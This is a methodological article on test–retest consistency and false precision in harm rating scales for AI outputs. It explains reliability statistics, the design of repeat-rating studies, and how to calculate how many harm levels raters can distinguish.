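# Test–retest consistency and false precision in harm rating scales

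## What a fine-grained harm score claims

A harm score is a number indicating how harmful an item is, where the item might be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response or a reported incident. Developers and researchers use harm scores to compare AI systems, train them and decide which outputs a filter should block. Many of these scores come from people, and many others come from AI judges, which are language models prompted to give scores in place of human raters.

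Suppose a rater scores a chatbot's answer to a question about household chemicals as 6 on a harm scale from 1 to 10. Two weeks later, having forgotten that score, the rater gives the same answer a 7. Now suppose that, in a single sitting, this rater gives one response a 6 and a different response a 7. That one-point difference is weak evidence on its own that the second response is worse, because the rater's two scores for an identical answer differed by just as much. One such change is little evidence that the rater is inconsistent on other items, but if each rater scores every item only once, the data can't show whether they are.

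### The scales in use

The simplest format is a yes/no label, safe or unsafe. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, argue that such labels are too coarse for training and testing AI systems, and describe growing use of scales with several ordered steps. A labelled five-point scale describes every number, as in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where 1 means "not at all harmful". Some seven-point scales run from negative to positive, like the −3 to 3 scale in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025). Longer scales may describe only their two ends. The instructions to an AI judge in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) define 1 as completely harmless and 10 as extremely harmful, but don't define the eight numbers in between. Sliders and other continuous scales are the most fine-grained. For *PluriHarms* (2026),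 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children.

Granularity is the number of different values a scale offers the rater: two for a yes/no label, five or seven for the labelled scales, eleven for 0 to 10, and 101 for a slider that records whole numbers from 0 to 100. High granularity is attractive because a rater who thinks one response is slightly worse than another can record that on a slider but not on a yes/no form. However, the rater may not have the same slight preference two weeks later.

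### Order and distance

A harm score puts items in order, and people who compute with harm scores usually assume something more. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, drew the line that most later writers use. On an ordinal scale the numbers carry order and nothing else. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, and any relabelling that keeps the order leaves such a scale as good as it was. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees centigrade is the familiar case: the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 31. (Twenty degrees is still not "twice as warm" as ten, because the zero point is a convention.)

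Harm scales are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. On the five-point scale in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 2 means minor, negligible impact, 3 means noticeable but manageable harm, 4 means significant harm with long-lasting consequences, and 5 means severe harm that may be irreversible. These descriptions don't establish that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Averaging the scores treats the two steps as equal, because a rise from 4 to 5 in one response cancels a fall from 3 to 2 in another.

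The choice of numeric labels can change which of two AI systems looks worse. Suppose three responses from model X all score 3, while three from model Y score 1, 2 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.67, so X looks more harmful. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) points out that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same ordinal information as 1 to 5. With those labels, X averages 7 and Y averages 14.67, so Y looks about twice as harmful. X has the higher median (the middle of the three scores) with either set of labels. An ordinal scale doesn't determine how much one extremely harmful response should weigh against several moderate ones.

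Stevens held that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that they often lead to fruitful results and that outlawing them would probably serve no good purpose. Syiem and Velloso describe a dispute that has gone on for nearly a century. Some methodologists defend averages when each score already combines several questions, but there is broad agreement that answers to a single question should not be averaged, and a harm score is very often the answer to a single question. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that assuming equal steps can produce false alarms and can also hide real effects. However, relabelling the scale while keeping its order can reverse which of two models has the higher average only if their score distributions cross, as in the example above. If model Y's scores, sorted from lowest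 to highest, match or exceed model X's at every position, Y's average is at least as high under any such relabelling.

Unequal steps are a separate problem from inconsistent raters, because a rater could give each item the same score every time on a scale whose steps differ in size.

### Granularity is not resolution

Resolution is the number of levels of harm that the ratings can distinguish, and it can be far lower than granularity. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. A person describing their mood can probably tell a 1 from a 2 on a five-point scale, but as the scale grows to 20, 100 or 1,000 points, adjacent options eventually stop corresponding to any difference the person can detect. Sun and colleagues treat a 0-to-100 slider as a 101-point rating scale, since a continuous line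 need not yield a continuous measurement.

Clustered scores and unstable scores both reduce a scale's resolution. Mishra and colleagues note that some raters use only the ends of the scale, while others cluster all their scores around a few favourites. Someone who only clicks 0, 50 or 100 on a slider can express at most three levels. A rater might also use all 101 values and still separate only a few levels, because the same item gets a 40 one week and a 60 the next. A histogram of the scores shows clustering but not instability, since fine judgement and noise can produce the same wide, smooth spread.

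### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

Test–retest consistency is how closely a rater's second score for an item matches the first. Medical researchers often call this intra-rater reliability. Agreement between raters is how closely different people's scores for the same item match. One can be perfect when the other is absent, as in a small invented example in which two raters score four responses on a 1-to-10 scale and score them again two weeks later.

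| Response | Rater A, first score | Rater A, second score | Rater B, first score | Rater B, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Both raters are perfectly consistent, but they never give the same score as each other. Neither shows occasion noise, which is variation in one rater's scores for an unchanged item from one occasion to another. An evaluator who had collected only the first scores would see the raters disagree on every item and might well conclude that they were careless.

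The raters in the table share an ordering, since B always scores two points above A. Whether that counts as agreement depends on what the scores are for, and standard statistics have versions for either case. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a family of reliability measures in which values near 1 indicate high reliability. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* (Królikowska, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a "consistency" form, which ignores a fixed gap between raters, from an "absolute agreement" form, which counts the gap as error. For the first scores of A and B, the consistency form gives 1 and the absolute agreement form gives about 0.68. A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret if its form isn't stated.

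Real raters also differ in ways that no fixed gap describes. One may find insults worse than dangerous advice, while another thinks the reverse. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) proposes reading raters' agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with each other. On its reading, raters who are steady individually but disagree with each other probably hold different views, whereas raters who are unsteady and disagree may be facing ambiguous items or doing poor work. The paper's small experiment did not confirm that the scheme can separate these causes, so its results are best treated as a reason to check further. Very few researchers have the data to try it. The paper's search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found only 56 relevant ones that measured whether raters agreed with themselves.

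### Random error and constant bias

Rater B's extra two points might be a constant bias, an error that shifts every score in the same direction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are perfectly repeatable but wrong. Random error has no fixed direction and makes readings vary even when the temperature has not changed.

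Scoring items twice reveals random error but not constant bias. Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)* that the "true" score of measurement theory is the average a person would get over endless repeats, and that it concerns consistency, not accuracy. A rater who underestimates the danger of every answer about pathogens by the same amount both times will show no error on a retest.

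The two errors also affect different uses of the scores. If one rater scores two responses, a constant bias cancels out of the difference between the scores, but the random errors in both scores add to its uncertainty. Bias matters when different raters score different systems, since a lenient judge can make one system look better than another scored by a strict judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating each judge's severity. Bias also matters for cut-offs. Under a rule that blocks everything scored 7 or above, rater B would block three of the four responses in the table and rater A only one.

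### How large the error is, and compared with what

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things scored, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, half the variation is real and half is error. Because reliability is a share, it depends on which items go into the study. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives the example of a bathroom scale, which reliably shows that a brick is heavier than a feather but is useless for finding small differences between bricks from the same factory. Likewise, almost any attentive rater will have high reliability on a test set that mixes questions about the weather with requests for help in trafficking children, but that is very weak evidence that the rater can rank ten borderline medical answers.

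The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a single score, is more useful for interpreting a one-point gap because it is expressed in scale points. Multiplying it by about 2.8 gives the smallest detectable difference, which is the gap that two single scores must exceed before noise becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% standard. If a rater's scores on a 1-to-10 scale typically err by one point, noise could easily explain the gap between a 6 and a 7 or an 8, but is an unlikely explanation for the gap between a 6 and a 9. Errors can be large even when reliability is high. *How much habituation is enough?*, an article that presents a software tool for behavioural research, reports that an ICC of 0.9 or more can accompany test–retest errors that average 20% and reach 90% at worst.

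### Three forms of false precision

False precision means reporting or using score differences finer than the resolution of the underlying ratings. It takes three forms in harm scoring.

People read meaning into small gaps between single scores, such as a 6 and a 7. This happens whenever someone sorts responses by score and treats adjacent ones as different.

Reports include decimals that the ratings do not support. Three raters who give 6, 6 and 7 produce an average of 6.33. If one of them had scored a point higher, the average would have been 6.67. The second decimal place comes from dividing by three, and the difference between the two averages comes entirely from a one-point change that one rater might reverse next week.

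Evaluators also set cut-offs more precisely than the measurement error allows. Under a rule that blocks responses scored 7 or above, the answer about household chemicals passes on the first occasion and fails on the second. Using a cut-off is reasonable even though some cases will be borderline, but it is false precision to treat the scores as proof of which side each borderline item belongs on. If single scores on a 100-point slider are typically off by ten points, raising the cut-off from 70 to 72 will block somewhat fewer items overall, but which items are no longer blocked will depend largely on chance.

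### Why a coarse score can give a precise average

A panel mean, the average score that a group of raters gives an item, can be precise even when each individual score is coarse. Suppose 100 raters score one response from 0 to 100, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points. A single score supports little more than a rating of "low", "middling" or "high". But independent errors partly cancel when scores are averaged, and the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so the panel mean has a typical error of only about 2 points. If two responses have panel means of 62 and 71, they very probably do differ in how harmful people like these raters find them on average, but scores of 62 and 71 from a single rater would not show this.

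Averaging across raters can make ratings much more reliable. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, the ICC for ratings of recorded emotional speech was 0.751 for a single rater's judgement and 0.99 for the average across raters. Both figures come from the same raters and recordings.

Averaging cannot remove an error that the raters share. If the whole panel underrates a danger that only a chemist would notice, adding more raters of the same sort will make the wrong answer look more exact. A precise mean also may not describe anyone's opinion. When half a panel says 20 and half says 80, the mean of 50 may be very stable even though nobody holds that view. This is a real possibility for harm ratings, since the raters in *PluriHarms* disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to high harm than about mild ones. Taking a mean also still assumes that the steps on the scale are equal,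 however many people contribute ratings.

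## Designing a study in which raters score the same items twice

The differences between raters' first and second scores measure random error only if raters judge each item afresh, because someone who remembers giving a 6 can repeat it without thinking. Conditions also have to be the same both times, or the effect of a change in the surroundings will look like inconsistency in the rater.

### Which items to repeat

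People are least consistent about borderline cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, but only 86% to 88% when the pair divided the group. Repeating only the divisive pairs would understate how consistent people are across ordinary cases, and repeating only the easy pairs would overstate it.

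With numerical harm scores the distortion can be much larger, since reliability also depends on how far apart the items are. Suppose a rater's scores on a 0-to-100 slider typically err by 12 points on borderline responses and by 3 points on obviously harmless or obviously severe ones. If a study uses only borderline responses whose true levels have a standard deviation of 8 points, reliability is 8² / (8² + 12²), or 0.31. If half the responses sit at 5 and half at 95, the standard deviation of the true levels is 45 and reliability is 45² / (45² + 3²), or 0.996. The same rater would look nearly useless in one study and nearly perfect in the other. (Errors shrink near the ends partly because the slider stops there. A rater who gave 100 can't go higher next time.)

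Some published studies over-represent hard items among those they repeat. *Consistency is Key* repeated 50 items in each of its four labelling tasks, and earlier annotators had disagreed on all of them. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) examined a system that security professionals use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The study repeated four flaws, two of them chosen because raters had disagreed about them more than about similar ones. Such samples may give accurate results for hard items, but they probably exaggerate the inconsistency in a normal workload.

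A better plan is to cover the whole range, include extra borderline items, and calculate the error separately for each region of the scale. The evaluator can then weight the results to match the real workload. In the example above, a study with equal numbers of clear and borderline items would put the typical error at 8.7 points (the square root of the average squared error). If only a tenth of the real workload is borderline, the typical error for that workload is 4.7 points. Anyone setting a cut-off in the borderline region still needs the 12-point figure.

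The evaluator should sort items into regions using other people's scores. If the evaluator uses a rater's own first scores, the highest will be partly due to upward errors, so the second scores for those items will fall on average and the rater will seem to have grown more lenient. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, avoided this when they prepared an experiment on research ethics. They had 361 online raters each score a subset of 381 short research proposals, and used the average scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical groups. They kept the proposals in each group that raters agreed on most. This selection suited their experiment, but in a consistency study it would remove many of the items that most need testing.

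### How many items and raters

Repeating more items gives a more precise estimate of each rater's typical error. If errors are roughly bell-shaped, an estimate from *n* pairs of scores has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2*n*). With 10 pairs, the 95% margin is about 44%, so a rater whose typical error is 10 points could be estimated at 6 or 14. With 40 pairs, the margin falls to 22%, which puts the estimate between roughly 8 and 12 points.

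More items can't make up for too few raters, because raters differ so much in consistency. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label the same texts as hateful or not twice, and the share of labels that a rater repeated ranged from 20% to 92%. Suppose raters' typical errors average 10 points and vary between raters with a standard deviation of 4. An estimate of that average from 5 raters is uncertain by about 1.8 points, however many items each of them scores, while an estimate from 40 raters is uncertain by about 0.6.

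Fatigue limits how many items each rater can score. When Wunder and colleagues tried out their survey on 18 experts, each expert scored ten flaws at about four minutes apiece, and several said they felt depleted. In the main survey, the researchers asked each participant to score four flaws.

Many raters also fail to come back. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their larger experiment, which had ten sessions, and only 29 answered everything. Of the 196 people in the main survey by Wunder and colleagues, 115 agreed to further contact and 59 took part nine months later. Those who return may be more conscientious than those who don't, which would make consistency look better than it is. Comparing the two groups' first-session scores and attention checks gives some idea of whether it has.

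### How long to wait

If the gap between the two ratings is short, raters may answer from memory. If it is long, their views may have changed, or events may have made a topic seem more dangerous, and then a different score is not random error. Researchers have paid little attention to the length of the gap. Of the 56 papers that *Consistency is Key* reviewed, 15 gave too little information to work it out. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, and the rest waited between a few minutes and a year.

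Two studies in that review compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), annotators linked the characters of Chinese sentences to the English words that translate them, then repeated the work later. Their agreement with their earlier links was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. These figures are F-scores, which combine the share of new links that match old ones with the share of old links that reappear. The mismatch roughly tripled between one week and one month, but the size of this trend is uncertain because the paper doesn't state how many annotators or sentences the figures are based on.

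Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, paid online workers to rate how positive or negative words and phrases are on a scale from −4 to 4, and showed 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Workers changed their score 37% of the time. In averages over 12-hour periods, the share of scores that changed rose with the length of the gap. If workers chose when to return, some of this rise could reflect differences between those who returned sooner and those who returned later.

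Fading memory and real changes of view would both produce this pattern, and neither study separates them. Neither study shows where the decline stops, because the intervals in Kiritchenko and Mohammad end after a few days, and consistency in Li and colleagues' data was still falling at a month. Even so, both *Consistency is Key* and Abercrombie and colleagues cite these two studies as grounds for waiting two weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues' own raters returned after two to eight weeks, and those with longer gaps were no less consistent. But the analysis had only 22 raters with one interval each, so it could easily have missed a modest decline.

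Two weeks is a sensible default for harm scores, but it's a convention, and nobody has shown that raters have forgotten their answers by then. Researchers can check this by repeating some items after two weeks and others, chosen at random, after six. If the differences between first and second scores are about the same size at both intervals, memory and changing views probably both matter little over that period. If the differences are larger at six weeks, it helps to ask raters which items they remember. Remembered items will show smaller differences if memory is making scores more consistent. This comparison should use items of similar harm, because shocking requests are easy both to remember and to score.

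### Hiding the repeats

Adding new items is the safest way to disguise the repeated ones, because it leaves them unchanged. Wunder and colleagues mixed the two flaws that each person had already scored with two unfamiliar ones. In the smaller of their two experiments, Boerstler and colleagues hid six repeated scenarios among 60 in each session. However, new items take up rater time without producing pairs of scores. Shuffling the order takes no extra rater time, and it stops raters from recalling an answer by its place in the sequence.

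When raters compare two options, the evaluator can also swap the sides, which reveals anyone who always clicks on the left. Boerstler and colleagues moved the patients between left and right and reordered the facts about them. Abercrombie and colleagues similarly shuffled the "hateful" and "not hateful" options for single items. Reversing a numerical scale doesn't work as well. If a slider runs from harmless to harmful on one day and the other way on the next, some raters will misread it and make errors that they wouldn't make in ordinary scoring.

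If raters would recognise a repeated item, the evaluator can change names and other incidental details. However, a new name can suggest a different age, sex or ethnicity, and swapping one chemical for another can change the danger. Before using altered versions, the evaluator can show the original to one group of new raters and the altered version to another, and check that the average scores match. Translation disguises an item more thoroughly. Abercrombie and colleagues used bilingual raters and showed them half the repeated items in the other language. Raters repeated 77% of their labels on those items and 72% on the others, so the change of language did not appear to reduce consistency in this small sample.

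Raters should know before they consent that some items may recur. They shouldn't be told that the study measures consistency, since that would encourage them to try to recall their earlier scores.

### Repeats within a session and between sessions

Repeating an item within a session reveals error from slips, hesitation and imprecise use of the slider. Repeating it on a different day also reveals error from changes between days, such as a different mood or a stricter standard. Researchers need both kinds of repeat to tell how much of the error comes from the day. Boerstler and colleagues therefore showed each repeated scenario twice in every session of their larger experiment.

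Suppose the typical error is 6 points within a session and 10 points between days. The squares of independent errors add, so differences between days contribute √(10² − 6²), or 8 points. Averaging three scores that a rater gives an item in one afternoon would then remove little of the error, and averaging three scores given on different days would remove much more. The 6 is probably too low and the 8 too high, because raters remember more of their answers within a session.

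### Inattention and fatigue

Inattention tends to produce a few very large gaps, such as a 5 followed by a 90, amid otherwise steady scores. The usual safeguard is a check question. Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored 5% of the terms themselves and discarded all the work of anyone whose accuracy on those terms fell below 70%. This is risky for harm scores because an attentive rater may fail by disagreeing with the researchers. Boerstler and colleagues used checks that don't depend on opinion. In two scenarios per session, one patient would lose years of life by receiving the kidney. They dropped only the sessions in which a participant failed a check.

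Carelessness probably explains only part of the inconsistency. In Boerstler and colleagues' three divisive scenarios, participants took longer over the choices that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one scenario. Deleting fast answers would therefore leave most of this instability. Excluding people also makes the remaining raters less like the ones who will do the real scoring, so the evaluator should report results with and without the exclusions. Abercrombie and colleagues excluded 6 of their 28 returning raters for failing checks and found similar agreement either way.

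If fatigue affects the scores, gaps between paired scores will widen towards the end of a session, and scores may bunch around a few values. Short sessions and breaks reduce fatigue. Giving each rater the items in a separate random order keeps it from always affecting the same items.

### The mix of surrounding items

A response can look worse because the other responses in the session are mild. According to the psychologist Parducci's range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025) summarise in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. The judgement is *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*, where *R* is the item's position in the range, scaled from 0 to 1, *F* is the share of the other items that are milder, and *w* is the weight on range.

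If a response has a true level of 50 and *w* is 0.5, a rater gives it 50 in a session whose items spread evenly from 0 to 100, because *R* and *F* are both 0.5. If the second session has the same extremes but 90% of its items are milder than this response, *F* rises to 0.9 and the same response scores 70. If the worst item in that session is also only a 60 instead of 100, *R* rises to 0.83 and the score to about 87.

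Levari and colleagues tested what happens when one kind of item becomes rare. In their first experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the colour range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call purplish dots blue, though they had earlier rejected them. The judgements of students who saw a constant mix hardly changed. In the experiment closest to harm scoring, 84 students approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. These were yes/no decisions, so applying the result to a 10-point scale is an inference, though range-frequency theory predicts the same shift on such a scale.

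The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become rarer. It also persisted when they asked participants to answer consistently and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent, although the estimated effect was smaller with the money than without it. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common.

Later work has narrowed the claim. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari later reported that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare items also become more extreme, so that ambiguous items keep their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal, because studies of body size found it in judgements of women but not of men. Another explanation is that the items and answers just before each judgement influence it, which would happen even if the mix of items stayed constant.

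Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin-lesion images, describes the classic visual search result that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* attributes the direction of the effect partly to whether people are told after each trial if they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made observers too ready to report cancer. Harm raters who get no feedback are closer to Levari's participants, but corrections from a supervisor midway through a study could change the direction of the effect.

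A change in the mix of items between sessions moves most of a rater's repeat scores in the same direction, with the largest movement in the middle of the scale, whereas random errors go up about as often as down. The evaluator should therefore look at the average signed difference between sessions as well as the size of the gaps. To prevent such shifts, each session needs the same proportions of mild, borderline and severe items, the same examples at both ends of the scale, and the same policy on feedback. The instructions, scale labels and screen layout should also stay fixed. The order of items should change, because if every item follows the same neighbour both times, any effect of that neighbour repeats too, and the rater looks more consistent than they would in ordinary work.

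### A specimen protocol

The following design suits a team that scores chatbot responses from 0 to 100 and wants to know how far apart two scores must be before it can trust the difference.

Twenty people who take no further part in the study first score about 150 candidate responses. The team sorts the responses into five bands by average score and picks 40 core items: 6 from the mildest band, then 8, 12 and 8 from the middle three, and 6 from the most severe. It recruits 60 raters, expecting about 40 to finish. Each rater attends three sessions of roughly half an hour, for a total of at most about 90 hours of rating across all raters.

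| Screens in each session | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up items covering the whole range (the same each time, left out of the analysis) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Core items | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| New items in the same proportions | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Eight further new items, each shown twice | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Attention checks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 64 | 64 | 64 |

For each rater, a computer randomly chooses which half of the core items returns on day 14 and which on day 42, drawing equally from every band. It makes a new order for each session, with the warm-up items first and at least 20 screens between the two showings of any repeated item. The slider has no starting position, because a preset handle could pull scores towards it. Raters can take a break halfway. They get no feedback and don't see their earlier scores. The wording of the repeated items doesn't change.

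The attention checks are responses that nobody could reasonably misjudge, such as a plain weather report. If a rater scores one above 20, the team discards that rater's data for the session, following a rule set before the study starts. At the end of the last session, raters look again at ten of that session's repeated core items and ten of its new items, and mark those they remember from an earlier day.

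If 40 raters finish and pass every check, the team has 1,600 pairs of scores from different days, half of them two weeks apart and half six weeks apart. It also has 960 pairs from within a single session. Each rater supplies 40 of the between-day pairs, enough to estimate that person's typical error to within about 22%. A team that can't run the third session can leave it out, but it loses the comparison between the two intervals, and the margin for each rater widens to about 31%.

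## Calculating how many levels of harm raters can tell apart

Two scores per item are enough to estimate how large a rater's errors are and how many levels of harm the scores can separate. The calculations rest on a simple model:

score = lasting value + error

The lasting value is what measurement theory calls the "true" score, and it includes any constant bias the rater has. The model assumes that lasting values stay the same between sessions, that errors average to zero, and that the error in one session is unrelated to the lasting value and to the error in the next. These assumptions fail when raters change their minds, which changes the lasting values, or remember their earlier scores, which makes the errors in the two sessions related.

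Suppose a rater scores ten responses from 1 to 10 and scores them again two weeks later.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second score | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

### The size of the error

Subtracting the first score from the second cancels the lasting value and leaves the difference between two errors. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of that difference is twice the variance of one error, because the two errors are independent. The standard error of measurement is therefore the standard deviation of the differences divided by √2. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.10, so the standard error is 1.10 / 1.41, or 0.78 points.

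If two different responses have the same lasting value, the gap between their scores also has a standard deviation of 1.10. With bell-shaped errors, 95% of such gaps are smaller than 1.96 × 1.10, or 2.2 points, which is the smallest detectable difference. On a whole-number scale, this rater's scores for two responses have to be three points apart to pass the test. Vaz, Falkmer and colleagues (2013), in *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability*, call the same quantity the repeatability coefficient and calculate it as 2.77 times the standard error. (2.77 is 1.96 × √2.)

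Smaller gaps are still somewhat informative. If lasting values and errors are both bell-shaped, and two responses are drawn at random from a set like this one, the higher-scoring one has the higher lasting value about 80% of the time when the gap is one point and about 96% when it is two. A two-point gap still fails the 95% test, because two equally harmful responses would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The 96% figure is more favourable because it also takes into account that most pairs in this set differ a good deal. It would be much lower in a set of near-identical responses.

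### Reliability and the signal-to-noise ratio

Lasting values and errors are unrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. In the example, the variance is 5.39 for the first scores and 5.82 for the second, an average of 5.61. Subtracting the error variance of 0.78², or 0.61, leaves a variance of 5.00 for the lasting values. Their standard deviation (the "true SD" below) is √5, or 2.24 points.

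Reliability is the lasting variance divided by the total variance, 5.00 / 5.61, or 0.89. The signal-to-noise ratio, *G*, is the true SD divided by the standard error, 2.24 / 0.78, or 2.87. Each can be calculated from the other, since reliability equals *G*² / (1 + *G*²) and *G* equals √(reliability / (1 − reliability)).

A reader can calculate the error even if a paper gives only a reliability and the standard deviation of the scores. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, the standard error equals the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). Here that is 2.37 × √0.108, which again gives 0.78. If the published reliability measures agreement between raters, the calculated error will include their differences of opinion.

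### Counting levels as factories do

Manufacturers need to know whether a gauge can distinguish one part from another. According to *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011), General Motors developed a standard test for this in the 1960s, and the Automotive Industry Action Group took it over in 1989. Two or more operators each measure three to ten parts, two or three times each. In harm scoring, the responses are the parts and the raters are the operators.

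One result of such a study is the number of distinct categories:

number of distinct categories = √2 × true SD / standard error = 1.41 × *G*

*Number of Distinct Data Categories and Gage Repeatability and Reproducibility* (Carrión García and Grisales del Río, 2013) traces the formula to a 1989 book by Wheeler and Lyday. SigmaZone's *msa statistics*, a software help page that cites the industry manual, describes the result as the number of 97% confidence intervals that fit side by side across the expected variation in the product. The factor √2 follows from this description. A 97% interval extends about 2.12 standard errors either side of a measurement, so it is about 4.24 standard errors wide. If the product's variation spans six true SDs, 6*G* / 4.24, or 1.41*G*, intervals fit across it.

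For the ten responses, the formula gives 4.06, or four categories. According to *What is the number of distinct categories?*, a guide from the statistics software company Minitab, a gauge with two categories can separate parts only into high and low, and one with three can separate them into low, middle and high. The industry group recommends at least five categories, so this rater would fall short.

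The rater would also fail a companion rule, under which a gauge is unacceptable if its error exceeds 30% of the total standard deviation. The rater's error is 33% (0.78 / 2.37). Carrión García and Grisales del Río show that the two rules use the same ratio in different forms and that their thresholds conflict. A gauge with an error of 27% reaches the recommended five categories, but under the companion rule a gauge is clearly acceptable only if its error is 10% or less, which corresponds to at least 14 categories. The number of categories depends on the same ratio as the reliability, so it adds no information, but "four levels" is easier to interpret than "0.89".

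### Counting strata

The other count comes from Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models. In the version for ratings, the log-odds that a rater gives an item a 7 rather than a 6 depend on the item's level, the rater's severity and the threshold between those two scores. The model doesn't assume that the thresholds are evenly spaced. *VetScore* (2026) uses such a model to place the potential harm of claims in veterinary advice and the annotators' sensitivity on one scale.

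Wright and Masters defined strata in a 1982 book as levels whose centres lie three standard errors apart. Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, explain that three is a convenient figure just above the 2.77 needed for a difference at the 95% level. They assume that lasting values are bell-shaped, and count levels over the middle four true SDs, which hold just over 95% of the items. The outermost centres sit one standard error inside each end of that range. The distance between them is therefore 4*G* − 2 standard errors, which has room for (4*G* − 2) / 3 steps of three. Adding one, because four levels have three steps between them, gives

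number of strata = (4*G* + 1) / 3

The example yields (4 × 2.87 + 1) / 3, or 4.2 strata. Four levels spaced three standard errors apart and centred on the rater's average would lie at about 2, 4.3, 6.6 and 9 on the ten-point scale.

The two formulas agree closely because their differences offset each other. The gauge formula spaces its levels more widely but spreads them over six true SDs instead of four. In this example, six true SDs would be 13 points, wider than a 1-to-10 scale allows, so the assumptions behind strata suit a bounded harm scale better. Wright and Masters also mention a more cautious option, using *G* itself as the count, which they recommend when the most extreme items look like accidents of measurement. This would give the rater fewer than three levels.

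Applying the strata formula to raw scores, as here, brings back the assumption that the scale's steps are equal. A Rasch analysis usually reports the standard error of an estimate that combines several ratings of the item, so its count of strata can be much higher than the number of levels that a single score can separate.

### What it means to tell four levels apart

Two responses at neighbouring level centres have lasting values three standard errors apart, so single scores will put them in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. But not all responses sit at level centres. If an evaluator divides the scale into bands three standard errors wide, a response in the middle of an inner band will score outside it 13% of the time, and one on a boundary is equally likely to score on either side. For responses spread evenly across an inner band, about 27% of single scores fall in a different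 band. A scale with four levels therefore has room for four well-separated positions, but a rater will still make some mistakes when sorting responses into four groups.

The count is uncertain, so an evaluator should report a confidence interval with it. With ten responses, the 95% confidence interval for this rater runs from about two levels to about eight. If 40 responses had produced the same signal-to-noise ratio, the interval would run from about three to just under six. Wheeler similarly wrote, in a reply to a reader, that gauge studies estimate measurement error decently but use so few parts that their estimates of the variation between parts, and of every ratio that depends on it, are very uncertain.

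### The reliability that ten levels require

| Reliability | Signal-to-noise ratio (*G*) | Distinct categories | Strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.98 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

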